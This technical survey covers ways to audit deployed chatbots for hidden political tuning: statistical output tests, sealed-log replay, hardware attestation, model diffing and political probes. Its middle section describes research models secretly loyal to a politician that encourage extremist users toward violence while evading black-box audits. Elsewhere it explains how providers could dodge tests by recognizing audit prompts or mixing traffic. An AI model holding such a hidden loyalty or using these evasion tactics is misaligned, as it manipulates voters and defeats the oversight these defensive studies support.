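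A developer can unknowingly give an auditor a different model or prompt from the one users get. The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt bypassed xAI's code review, so an auditor who relied on the approved prompt would have read the wrong one. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

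Auditors have to compare a chatbot's answers statistically with those of a known copy of the model, because asking the chatbot what it is and matching answers word for word are both unreliable. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three open models a system prompt identifying them as Meta's Llama, the models' answers became a much less reliable guide to their identity. Across 100 questions, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the same models, even with random sampling switched off. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on other users' requests, are enough to change a word, and everything after it can then change too.

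### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the test that most later work starts from. It goes like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings, such as the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the public service and ten from the audited weights.
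3. Score how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token. Average this score within the service's answers (A), within the audited model's answers (B) and between the two sets (C). The distance is A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

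In simulations with known alterations, such as weights stored at lower precision, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Most such differences probably have ordinary causes, such as saving memory.

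In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. The test still detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. This is encouraging for political audits, because political fine-tuning would probably also leave a trace in answers unrelated to politics.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test to compare resellers that claim to provide access to commercial models against the official service. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

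### Mixed traffic and honest variation

A provider can weaken the test by using the other model only part of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a lower-precision copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it flags an unchanged model. An auditor would face this kind of mixture if a political line reached only some users or appeared only in answers about one candidate.

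Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the service each question once and the local copy 100 times. They score every answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then find where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If both are the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over many questions the positions should spread evenly. The questions come from real conversations, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognize.

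This method detected hidden system prompts 86% to 90% of the time, averaged over every possible share of altered traffic. But those prompts told the model to abandon its safety rules, and an instruction to treat one party slightly more favorably would change the answers far less. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested the method against a provider that knows how it works. In their comparison, the older test falsely flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer.

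*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses false alarms more generally. Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so the same model can behave differently across providers. The method scores how unlikely each answer is under the audited model, then finds the single temperature at which the whole batch looks most ordinary. This adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together. The method then counts the answers that still look very unusual and compares that number with the counts from a range of honest configurations.

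Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. The two earlier tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected a 10% substitution in the main comparisons. However, API-TAIL performed poorly in one setting where the substitute was the model's previous release, running on the developer's own platform. It never detected a 10% substitution there, and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This failure is worrying because an ordinary update from one release to the next is a natural place to introduce political tuning.

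*API-TAIL* also counts default system prompts as honest variation. This makes sense for a customer checking whether a provider is swapping in a cheaper model, but a hidden instruction to favor a party is a system prompt too, and the method could count its effect as honest variation. A political auditor should ask the developer to declare its exact prompt and settings, then run the audited weights with them and treat any other prompt as a discrepancy.

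### How much text an auditor needs

In an idealized case, an auditor can read token probabilities from both the approved model and a suspected replacement, and wants to know which one wrote some text from the public service. For each token, the auditor divides the replacement's probability by the approved model's and takes the logarithm, then adds up the logarithms for all the tokens.

Suppose the two models differ by 0.004 nats per token. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and researchers have measured small gaps of this kind in models trained to be loyal to a politician. If the replacement wrote the text, the sum grows by 0.004 per token on average. Evidence of 100 to 1 requires a sum of ln(100), or about 4.6. Reaching that sum takes roughly 4.6/0.004 = 1,150 tokens, or about 850 English words.

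This is an average, and results vary between samples of that length. For small differences, the sum has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 4.6), or 3, so 1,150 tokens would favor the wrong model around 6% of the time. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1 needs about 3,250 tokens.

An identity test should also include political questions alongside ordinary ones, because the whole difference may sit in the 1% of tokens that deal with politics. In that case, the gap on those tokens is 0.4 nats and a dozen of them are enough to detect it, while any number of questions about cooking would reveal nothing. Even strong evidence from such a test shows only that something differs, and the cause could as easily be a changed prompt as changed weights.

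An auditor who can't see a model's token probabilities has to estimate them from repeated answers, which takes far more text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared the two approaches by making small changes to open models. Their method sends a single letter, "x", reads the probabilities the service returns for the first token of its reply, and compares the averages with earlier ones. It used 20 output tokens per test and reached an AUROC of 0.92, while the test by Gao and colleagues used about 20,000 and reached 0.67. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

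In the later study, Chauvin and colleagues come close to this sensitivity using only the model's text output. They look for very short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences determine which token is returned, so repeated requests produce sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which requests return only one of them. They found such prompts for roughly three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

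| Test | What the auditor compares the service with | Answers needed from the service | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Audited weights, or the service's earlier answers | About 250 | Under $1 per audit |
| Zhu and colleagues | Audited weights | 100 | 100 requests, plus 100 local answers per prompt |
| *API-TAIL* | Audited weights | 200 | Under $0.16, plus a few minutes on one GPU |
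| Probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | The service's earlier probabilities | 10, of one token each | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues) | The service's earlier answers | 15, of one token each | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The two tests that need the fewest resources don't require the weights, so outsiders can use them on closed models. They show whether a service has changed since the first measurement, but they can't reveal political tuning that was already there. They become much more useful if, on the day the developer hands over the weights, the auditor checks that the service matches them and then takes the first measurement.

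### A mismatch doesn't locate the cause

Camargo describes this whole problem as a gap between two distributions, P_served for what the public service produces and P_ref for what a trusted copy produces. He measures the gap on a given prompt as

D = Σ P_served(w) × log(P_served(w) / P_ref(w)),

with the sum running over every possible next token w. This is the same quantity as the nats per token in the example above. If the service returns only text, he suggests estimating whether the answers' meaning lies closer to one framing of an issue than to its rival, over many repetitions. He also proposes checking whether the gap is concentrated in political topics, which would be a good way to separate a political change from a general one.

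None of this shows where the gap comes from. He proves that no one can tell from outputs alone whether a model's logits were steered or the model was trained differently. The same argument applies, less formally, to hidden prompts, search results and activation steering. He doesn't offer the proof as evidence of actual misconduct.

The proof covers a worst case, in which the steering imitates another model exactly. Real interventions are likely to be cruder, and Camargo accepts that response times, token probabilities or controlled experiments may narrow the possibilities. Even without knowing the cause of a mismatch, an auditor can say that the audit of the weights doesn't cover the product and ask the developer why.

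### What narrows the gap

#### Sealed logs

A developer could record its traffic in a sealed log, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and let an auditor replay a random sample. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show in *DiFR* how replay can work despite the randomness in chatbots' replies. The software picks tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. An auditor who has the seed and the full input, including any hidden prompt, can run the recorded conversation through the audited model and check whether it would have picked the same tokens.

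With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to detect the compression almost perfectly. Replay should also expose logit steering, because the steered service will sometimes pick a token that the audited weights would not have picked. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a rival method, in which the provider sends fingerprints of its activations, cannot do this because a provider could write any text it liked and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

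Replay requires no extra computing from the provider, and the auditor can process a finished answer several times faster than a model can write one. Storage and privacy are bigger problems, since the log contains users' conversations. Sealing can't guarantee that the log is complete, but an auditor can test for omissions by asking questions from ordinary accounts and looking for them in the log later.

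#### Secure hardware

Some recent processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement, called an attestation, of which code and data they loaded. An auditor can compare the fingerprint of the weights in the attestation with that of the audited copy. Cai and colleagues measured how much this isolation slowed a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The delay before the first token rose by 9% to 16%. Total output fell by 15% with one request at a time, but only by 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs.

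That is feasible, but the provider has to adopt the system and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The alternative, a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, is currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

Camargo's basic formula for an attestation is a signature over fingerprints of the weights, the steering and filtering policies, the sampling settings and the serving code, together with the time. The system prompt and the search system appear only in a longer list that he proposes as a future standard. A political audit needs the longer list, since the best-documented changes to Grok were changes to its prompt. Even a complete attestation would prove only that the declared system ran, so someone would still have to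 read the prompt and judge whether it favors a side.

#### Reading the serving code

The serving code assembles the prompt, loads the weights, picks the tokens and filters the answer. An auditor who reads it can look for added activation directions, adjustments to logits, and rules that send some users or topics to a different model. Reading the code is the most direct way to find which component causes a mismatch. It requires skilled people and the developer's cooperation, and there appears to be no published account of what it costs for a large chatbot. The code in a company's repository may also differ from the code on its servers, so the inspection is worth much more when an attestation confirms that the servers run the inspected code.

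#### Unannounced repeat tests

A one-off check goes out of date with the next update. The old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July 2025 were live for 16 hours, so one test a day at a random hour would have had a one-in-three chance of missing them. Hourly tests would have run while the instructions were live, and they cost almost nothing at the prices in the table.

Explaining a detected change is harder than detecting it. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. A regulator could require an answer, which researchers can't do.

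A provider could also learn to recognize the test prompts and send them to the approved model. A prompt containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot, so an auditor should mix such prompts with ordinary questions. These monitors also test developer interfaces, but xAI's altered prompts were in the version of Grok on X, so a test of the developer interface could have shown nothing unusual.

#### Accounts, languages and regions

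Camargo recommends repeating measurements across languages, locations, account types and conversation histories, because a service can steer some users differently from others. He describes a hypothetical system that steers harder when a user's profile suggests they are open to persuasion. A test from one new account in one country wouldn't detect that stronger steering.

Five languages, four regions and three types of account make 60 combinations, which require 15,000 answers at 250 each. With the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 60 tests would raise a false alarm even if nothing differed, so each test needs a stricter threshold and therefore more data. Consumer apps are harder to test because they often don't let the user control temperature and may use memories of earlier chats. A sensible compromise is to test a random selection of combinations each month, without announcing which,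 and to do more testing in places where an election is close.

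## What tests of a model's answers can and cannot find

An audit of a model's politics should begin with its answers. Asking questions is easy, works on any chatbot and needs no cooperation from the developer. It also measures what the public cares about, since a political slant that never affects an answer can't influence anybody.

Answer tests are also the baseline for judging internal methods, which don't always do better. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audited 216 test models that insert a particular name, place or sentence whenever a user asks for one kind of task, such as a short poem. Comparing each model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model pointed to the affected task, and comparing the models' internals worked no better. The auditor then looked for words that recurred in the tuned model's answers but never appeared in the base model's.

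### Detecting a shift on one theme

Kröger and Barkett adapted their monitoring test from a method for catching companies that copy someone else's system prompt. It works like this:

1. Write a few open questions on a sensitive theme. They had GPT-4o write five per theme, such as what values schools should emphasize.
2. Ask each question several times, and do the same again at a later date.
3. Run every answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Average the lists for each date to get μ₁ and μ₂.
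4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
5. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two dates, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, and raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one.

They simulated the passage of time by changing the system prompt between batches. In one experiment, they added a religious worldview from a list of 20 that included atheism. In another, they told the model that it quietly sympathized with a conspiracy theory or political controversy and should let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions didn't mention the topic either. In the last experiment, they rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview.

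| Experiment | Models | Changed prompts detected | Unchanged prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are very good results, but the comparison was easy. The two prompts in every control pair were identical, so the experiments show that the test can tell a changed prompt from an unchanged one, but not how often it would flag a harmless edit. The Grok result also comes from a single altered prompt tested repeatedly.

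Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, not fine-tuning, and acknowledge that they used few questions and topics. Their test, like others that compare answers from different dates, misses a political line that was there from the start. Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. Weekly tests on ten themes would produce about 26 a year at the 5% threshold, even if nothing changed.

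The statistic doesn't show which side a shift favors, so someone still has to read the answers. In one example, the model answered a neutral prompt about abortion by setting out common ground and points of dispute. Under a prompt with hidden conservative Christian values, it recommended support for mothers and alternatives such as adoption, and never mentioned religion. A reader who saw only the second answer might not suspect a hidden instruction, so it helps to have both batches.

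### Comparing a tuned model with its base

An auditor who has both a tuned model and its base can question them side by side, without needing old answers. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models that other groups had built from it. The three are Lapa, which is oriented toward Ukrainian users; MamayLM, a Bulgarian institute's model for Ukraine; and Saiga, which is oriented toward Russian users.

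The study tested four models on ten narratives that Russia has used about the war, including the claims that Russians and Ukrainians are one people and that a Nazi regime governs Ukraine. Each model had to divide 100% between the Russian narrative and the internationally recognized account. The questions came in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and in two formats. The model had to list and rank the arguments before giving its percentages in the detailed format, and give a quick summary in the conversational one. This produced 240 scores, one for each combination of model, narrative, language and format.

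Lapa was the least resistant to these narratives on the detailed prompts in Russian, although it is Ukrainian-oriented. It gave the recognized account 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the base model, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Lapa gave the recognized account 30% of the time and Saiga 95%. The two models listed much the same facts, but Saiga labeled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate historical objections.

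Ten questions were enough to expose a difference this large, without anyone looking inside the models. Anyone who had guessed each model's politics from its intended users would have suspected the wrong one. But the difference is not evidence of intent. Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's training text contained little political history, especially in Russian, though they did not examine that text.

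The size of the effect depended on the language. Lapa scored 9.5 points below the four-model average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian, so an audit in English alone would have found about half the gap that appeared in Russian. The answer format also affected the scores. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, the base model gave that position 75% in the conversational format and 35% in the detailed one. The detailed answer gave the 35% right after saying that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, so a percentage can mislead without the text around it.

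The study covered only one base model and one conflict, and it asked for percentages, which few chatbot users do. It ran each question five times, but random sampling was off, so the scores were identical and the repeats don't show whether ten other questions would give similar results.

### Letting software look for the differences

The researchers in both studies knew which topics to ask about. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, started instead from 1,000 ordinary prompts that users had sent to chatbots. They collected answers from two models, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions that recurred. They then tested the resulting claims on 500 new prompts.

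One test model had learned to give risky financial advice, and the method correctly reported that it gave harmful advice. That description applied to only 17 of 500 new pairs of answers (3.4%), though it identified the right model in all 17. A political slant could easily show up as rarely in everyday conversations, so a political audit needs a much larger share of political prompts.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a version in which a separate model read the answers and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into recognizable concepts, was applied to that model. It performed about as well as the simpler method, though its findings were often about punctuation or particular words. An interpretability tool therefore doesn't necessarily add anything. But this result isn't evidence against examining the suspect model's internals, because the autoencoder was applied only to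 the model reading the answers.

Both versions failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the model never stated that assumption in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption. They also say these methods haven't been tested enough to serve as a standalone safety audit.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind extended the idea in 2026 by letting an AI agent write its own questions. The agent had ten turns and could request up to five answers per prompt from each model. It started by assuming the models were identical, tried to disprove any apparent difference, and reported no difference if the evidence was weak. The team ran it 50 times per pair of models, with a different opening prompt each time. When the two models were the same, it rarely reported a difference.

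To test the agent on known differences, the team gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition. In one case, the model was told to reply in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent found that the model answered short English prompts in French and put the cutoff at about 180 characters. The agent was generally much better at finding the odd behavior than the condition that triggered it. When the condition was a spelling mistake, which none of the opening prompts contained, the agent missed the rule in one run and reported an unrelated difference in how the models identified themselves.

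For subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, the agent that could compare the altered model with a reference model nearly always did better than the one that could question only the altered model. Without a reference, an agent has little basis for judging that an answer is 10% too long, and the same is probably true of a mild political slant.

The agent also missed the hidden assumption about women. It instead found real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers with less formatting. Google DeepMind blames the test model, which differed from its base in many ways that were easier to notice. That is reasonable if the aim is to grade the agent, but a commercial model may also have changed in many other ways after political fine-tuning. The 50 opening prompts covered topics such as coding, recipes and travel. None asked about a current party or policy dispute,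 but an auditor could add such questions in an afternoon.

### A narrow loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe a much harder case for tests of a model's answers. They made versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that are secretly loyal to one politician. The models encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, only if the user already holds extreme views and acting on them would help that politician. Otherwise they behave as ordinary assistants.

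In test conversations that met the condition, the models acted on the loyalty about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. On ordinary prompts, their next-token predictions diverged from the original model's by less than 0.006 nats per token, a gap that can take a few thousand tokens to detect even with access to both models' probabilities.

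Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to reveal the loyalty:

- asking it directly whom it serves;
- writing the start of a confession and letting the model continue;
- doing the same in a "hidden scratchpad" where the model appears to plan its answer;
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text about a secretly loyal assistant;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well, so that it questions itself.

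They repeated all five methods at five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the politician and the condition. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best single method | All five methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
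| 3 | That, and the condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | That models can have secret loyalties, and the politician | 17% | 3% to 6% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the condition | 33% | 5% to 17% |

The percentages are verified detection rates for the three main models. Lamerton and Roger don't treat level 5 as a realistic audit, because the auditor already has the answer. At level 4, the highest rate for any method was 17%.

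A language model flagged possible confessions, and the researchers checked them by hand, rejecting about a third. The flagging model had instructions to accept an answer only if it named the politician, the condition and the harmful behavior, because models questioned this way often claim loyalties they don't have. The original Qwen models scored 0% at every level.

Lamerton and Roger point out that the samples are small. The 17% is five answers out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 34%, and even zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the 30 answers came from ten prompts, each used three times.

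They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and ran it 20 times for each model at each level. Up to level 4, it couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the loyal models showed the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the original 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them, perhaps because a small model can encourage an extremist without being loyal to anyone.

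Repeating the test with other politicians helps separate the two explanations. When the auditor knew the condition, the five confession methods detected a loyalty to the right politician in 18% of the 7B model's answers. With four other politicians substituted, the rate was 4% to 8%.

Planted behaviors in other test models have also been hard to detect with these methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that writing the start of a model's answer, or addressing the model outside its assistant role, failed to distinguish models with a planted behavior from controls. Training a small share of each model's parameters did distinguish them. The models in *AuditBench* (2026) also seldom disclose their planted behaviors when asked.

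Lamerton and Roger didn't test any white-box methods. The abstract of the conference version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* says white-box auditing is probably needed alongside answer tests. That is plausible, but the experiments show only that the answer tests did badly. Some of the failures may also come from the models, since the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. The researchers think a well-resourced attacker could make it more dependable.

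### Screening the training data

Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data in which the planted conversations were rarer. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
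|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

This result is encouraging because the screening prompt didn't mention politics or loyalty. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is true for a sample of 100, but in each sample two harmless conversations, about 2% of the harmless total, also got the top rating. At that rate, a dataset of a million conversations would produce around 20,000 false flags. More than half of the planted conversations probably didn't get the top rating, since random samples of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 of them.

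Ordinary political tuning would be harder to screen for. The planted conversations encouraged extreme acts, which stand out in any dataset. A thousand polite answers that each make one party's tax plan sound slightly more sensible would probably all get a 1. To catch the slant, a screener would have to compare how the whole dataset treats each side. Lamerton and Roger add that an attacker may be able to craft training data that screening doesn't catch.

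### What a search would cost

An auditor with no suspect could try every combination of beneficiary and condition. Suppose there are 50 possible beneficiaries (politicians, parties and governments) and 40 possible conditions, and each pair takes 20 conversations, as in the Petri audits:

50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad list. A well-funded regulator could probably pay for 40,000 automated conversations, but the search works only if the right beneficiary and the right condition are on the lists. Their own models required both an extreme user and a wish to act. If the real condition combines two items from the list of 40, there are 780 possibilities, and the search grows to 780,000 conversations. Repeating the search in other languages multiplies the number of conversations again.

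The original search covers 2,000 pairs, so a 5% threshold would give about 100 false alarms on a model with no loyalty, and the auditor would have to retest each one. A test of the right pair may also miss the loyalty. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, one of the three models trained on diluted data showed the loyalty in three of 20 conversations, and the other two never did.

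A tip makes the search much shorter. If a former employee names the politician, the auditor needs 1 × 40 × 20 = 800 conversations. Lamerton and Roger also suggest shortening the search by starting with the most likely beneficiaries and merging conditions that mean nearly the same thing.

An auditor doesn't have to guess what triggers a broad slant, because it affects a large share of political answers. If tuning raises how often a model picks one party from 50% to 60%, about 400 forced choices from each version give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Someone who wants to sway an electorate also has good reason to prefer a broad slant, since a loyalty that only extremists see reaches very few voters.

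Many realistic cases fall in between, such as a slant on a single referendum or one that appears only in answers to speakers of one language. General political questionnaires could miss these, but simple questions on the right subject would often expose them. An auditor can list upcoming votes, policies that affect the developer's business and causes its owners support, then ask the model about each in every language the product serves.

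## Reading political leaning from activations with probes

Tam's partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B comes from a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for a piece of text into a single score. Probes like this separate the American left from the right very well, but their scores are much harder to use as evidence that somebody tuned a model.

### Building a probe

An auditor builds a probe in four steps:

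1. Collect texts with known political labels, such as tweets by members of each party.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Call this list of numbers h.
3. Fit a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum w · h separates the labels.
4. Check the result on labeled texts that played no part in the fitting.

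For two labels, the standard method is logistic regression. It estimates the probability that a text is, say, Republican as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

and adjusts w and the constant b until the true labels are as probable as possible. For labels on a scale, such as a lawmaker's voting record scored from −1 to 1, researchers often use ridge regression, which chooses w to minimize

Σ (y − w · h)² + λ|w|²,

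where y is a text's label and the sum runs over all the texts. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with more weights than texts could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Both methods give a direction w in activation space, and the score of a new activation h is w · h.

A simpler direction needs no fitting. The auditor averages the activations for the Republican texts, averages those for the Democratic texts and subtracts one from the other:

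w = mean(h, Republican) − mean(h, Democratic).

This difference of means works with few texts, but it can be much less accurate than a fitted probe. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) compared the two at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.715, and the fitted probe reached 0.945 (0.935 on tweets held out from the fitting). Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. Another possible explanation is that tweets differ far more in length, tone and subject than in party, and a fitted probe, unlike a difference of means, can correct for that variation.

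Probe performance also depends on the layer. Tam's probes performed close to chance in the first few layers and passed 0.92 at layer 14 of 32. An auditor should choose the layer using the reference model alone, before looking at the suspect model, to avoid picking whichever layer shows the biggest difference.

### What probes have found

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open models for a statement by each of 552 US politicians (the president and every member of the 2019 to 2021 Congress). They recorded activations before the model began writing each statement. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they fitted a ridge probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate these scores from roll-call votes to place lawmakers on a scale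 from liberal to conservative. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads.

The linear probe on the best head in each model ranked politicians left out of the fitting with a correlation of about 0.85 to the true order, compared with about 0.15 when the labels were shuffled. Non-linear probes did no better overall, which supports the idea that a linear probe is enough. Without refitting, the same linear probes also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This is the best evidence that they measure something more general than memorized voting scores.

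A single left-right axis is still crude. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided it into four axes: equality against markets, global against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They assembled about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Fitted probes identified a statement's side with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model, while the difference of means ranged from 64% to 92%. These figures come from the best-performing layers, so they are slightly inflated. On questions from two online political quizzes, a probe trained on left and right alone became less accurate, while the four separate probes mostly kept their accuracy.

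In *The Neutral Mask* (June 2026), Tam found that training Llama into an assistant left the partisan direction in place but reduced the standard deviation of scores along it from 0.235 to 0.07. Since even a model with balanced answers has such a direction, finding one is not evidence that a model favors a political side.

The level of the score isn't evidence either, as Llama's Republican-looking scores showed. In Kim and colleagues' study, probe scores also suggested a conservative skew in Mistral 7B, but raters judged the essays it wrote without any intervention to be somewhat liberal.

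### Turning the probe into an audit test

Since the level is unreliable, an auditor should measure how far it moved between two models. The auditor fits the probe on the reference model and applies it, unchanged, to both models on the same neutral political prompts, such as a request to explain the effects of a minimum wage. Both models also read non-political control prompts, because training can shift activations for reasons unrelated to politics. The test statistic is

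net shift = (change on political prompts) − (change on control prompts).

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Average score | Reference model | Suspect model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Control prompts | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Net shift | | | 0.65 |

If the reference model's scores on political prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the net shift is 0.65/0.5 = 1.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that there were 100 prompts of each kind and that the changes on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each average change then has a standard error of 0.05, and the net shift has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. The net shift is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

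The auditor should say which standard deviation the test uses. In *The Neutral Mask*, the average score rose by 0.068 from the base model to the finished model. That rise is 0.29 of the base model's standard deviation and 0.97 of the finished model's.

When an auditor uses a probe to compare two models, both models should read the same text. If the auditor scores each model's own answers instead, the probe partly measures differences that anyone could see by reading those answers. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem in a related experiment by having one model read a fixed response under two system prompts. An auditor could similarly have two models read one fixed response.

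*Personality Vector* (2025) offers some support for using control prompts. It found that fine-tuning the same Llama model for personality changed the activations on a personality questionnaire but not noticeably on math problems. Math would be a poor control for a political audit, though, because a math problem or a steak recipe may not bring out the formal, itemized style that raised Llama's partisan scores. A better control is a question with the same format but no party politics, such as one asking for the arguments for and against learning the piano as an adult.

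Subtracting the controls can also hide a real political slant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can in effect add the same vector to a model's activations whatever the text. If that vector points along the political direction, political and control prompts shift equally and the net shift is zero, but the effect on users could still be political. When Tam pushed Llama's activations along the partisan direction, its answers changed on health care and even on which city to move to, but not on which car to buy. An auditor should therefore report both shifts as well as the difference between them.

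### How ordinary training complicates the test

The closest published test of this idea concerns safety. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They took difference-of-means directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, from the model before fine-tuning. During training, they repeatedly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction.

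Training Llama and Gemma on harmless math problems moved them in almost the same overall direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Distance alone wasn't enough to tell good models from bad ones either. Two Llama runs moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

The pattern across all seven traits worked much better. A formula that predicted misbehavior from this pattern missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent. Nghiem and colleagues had to calibrate the formula for each model, using other training runs whose behavior they had measured. They say a change in model or training method may require recalibration.

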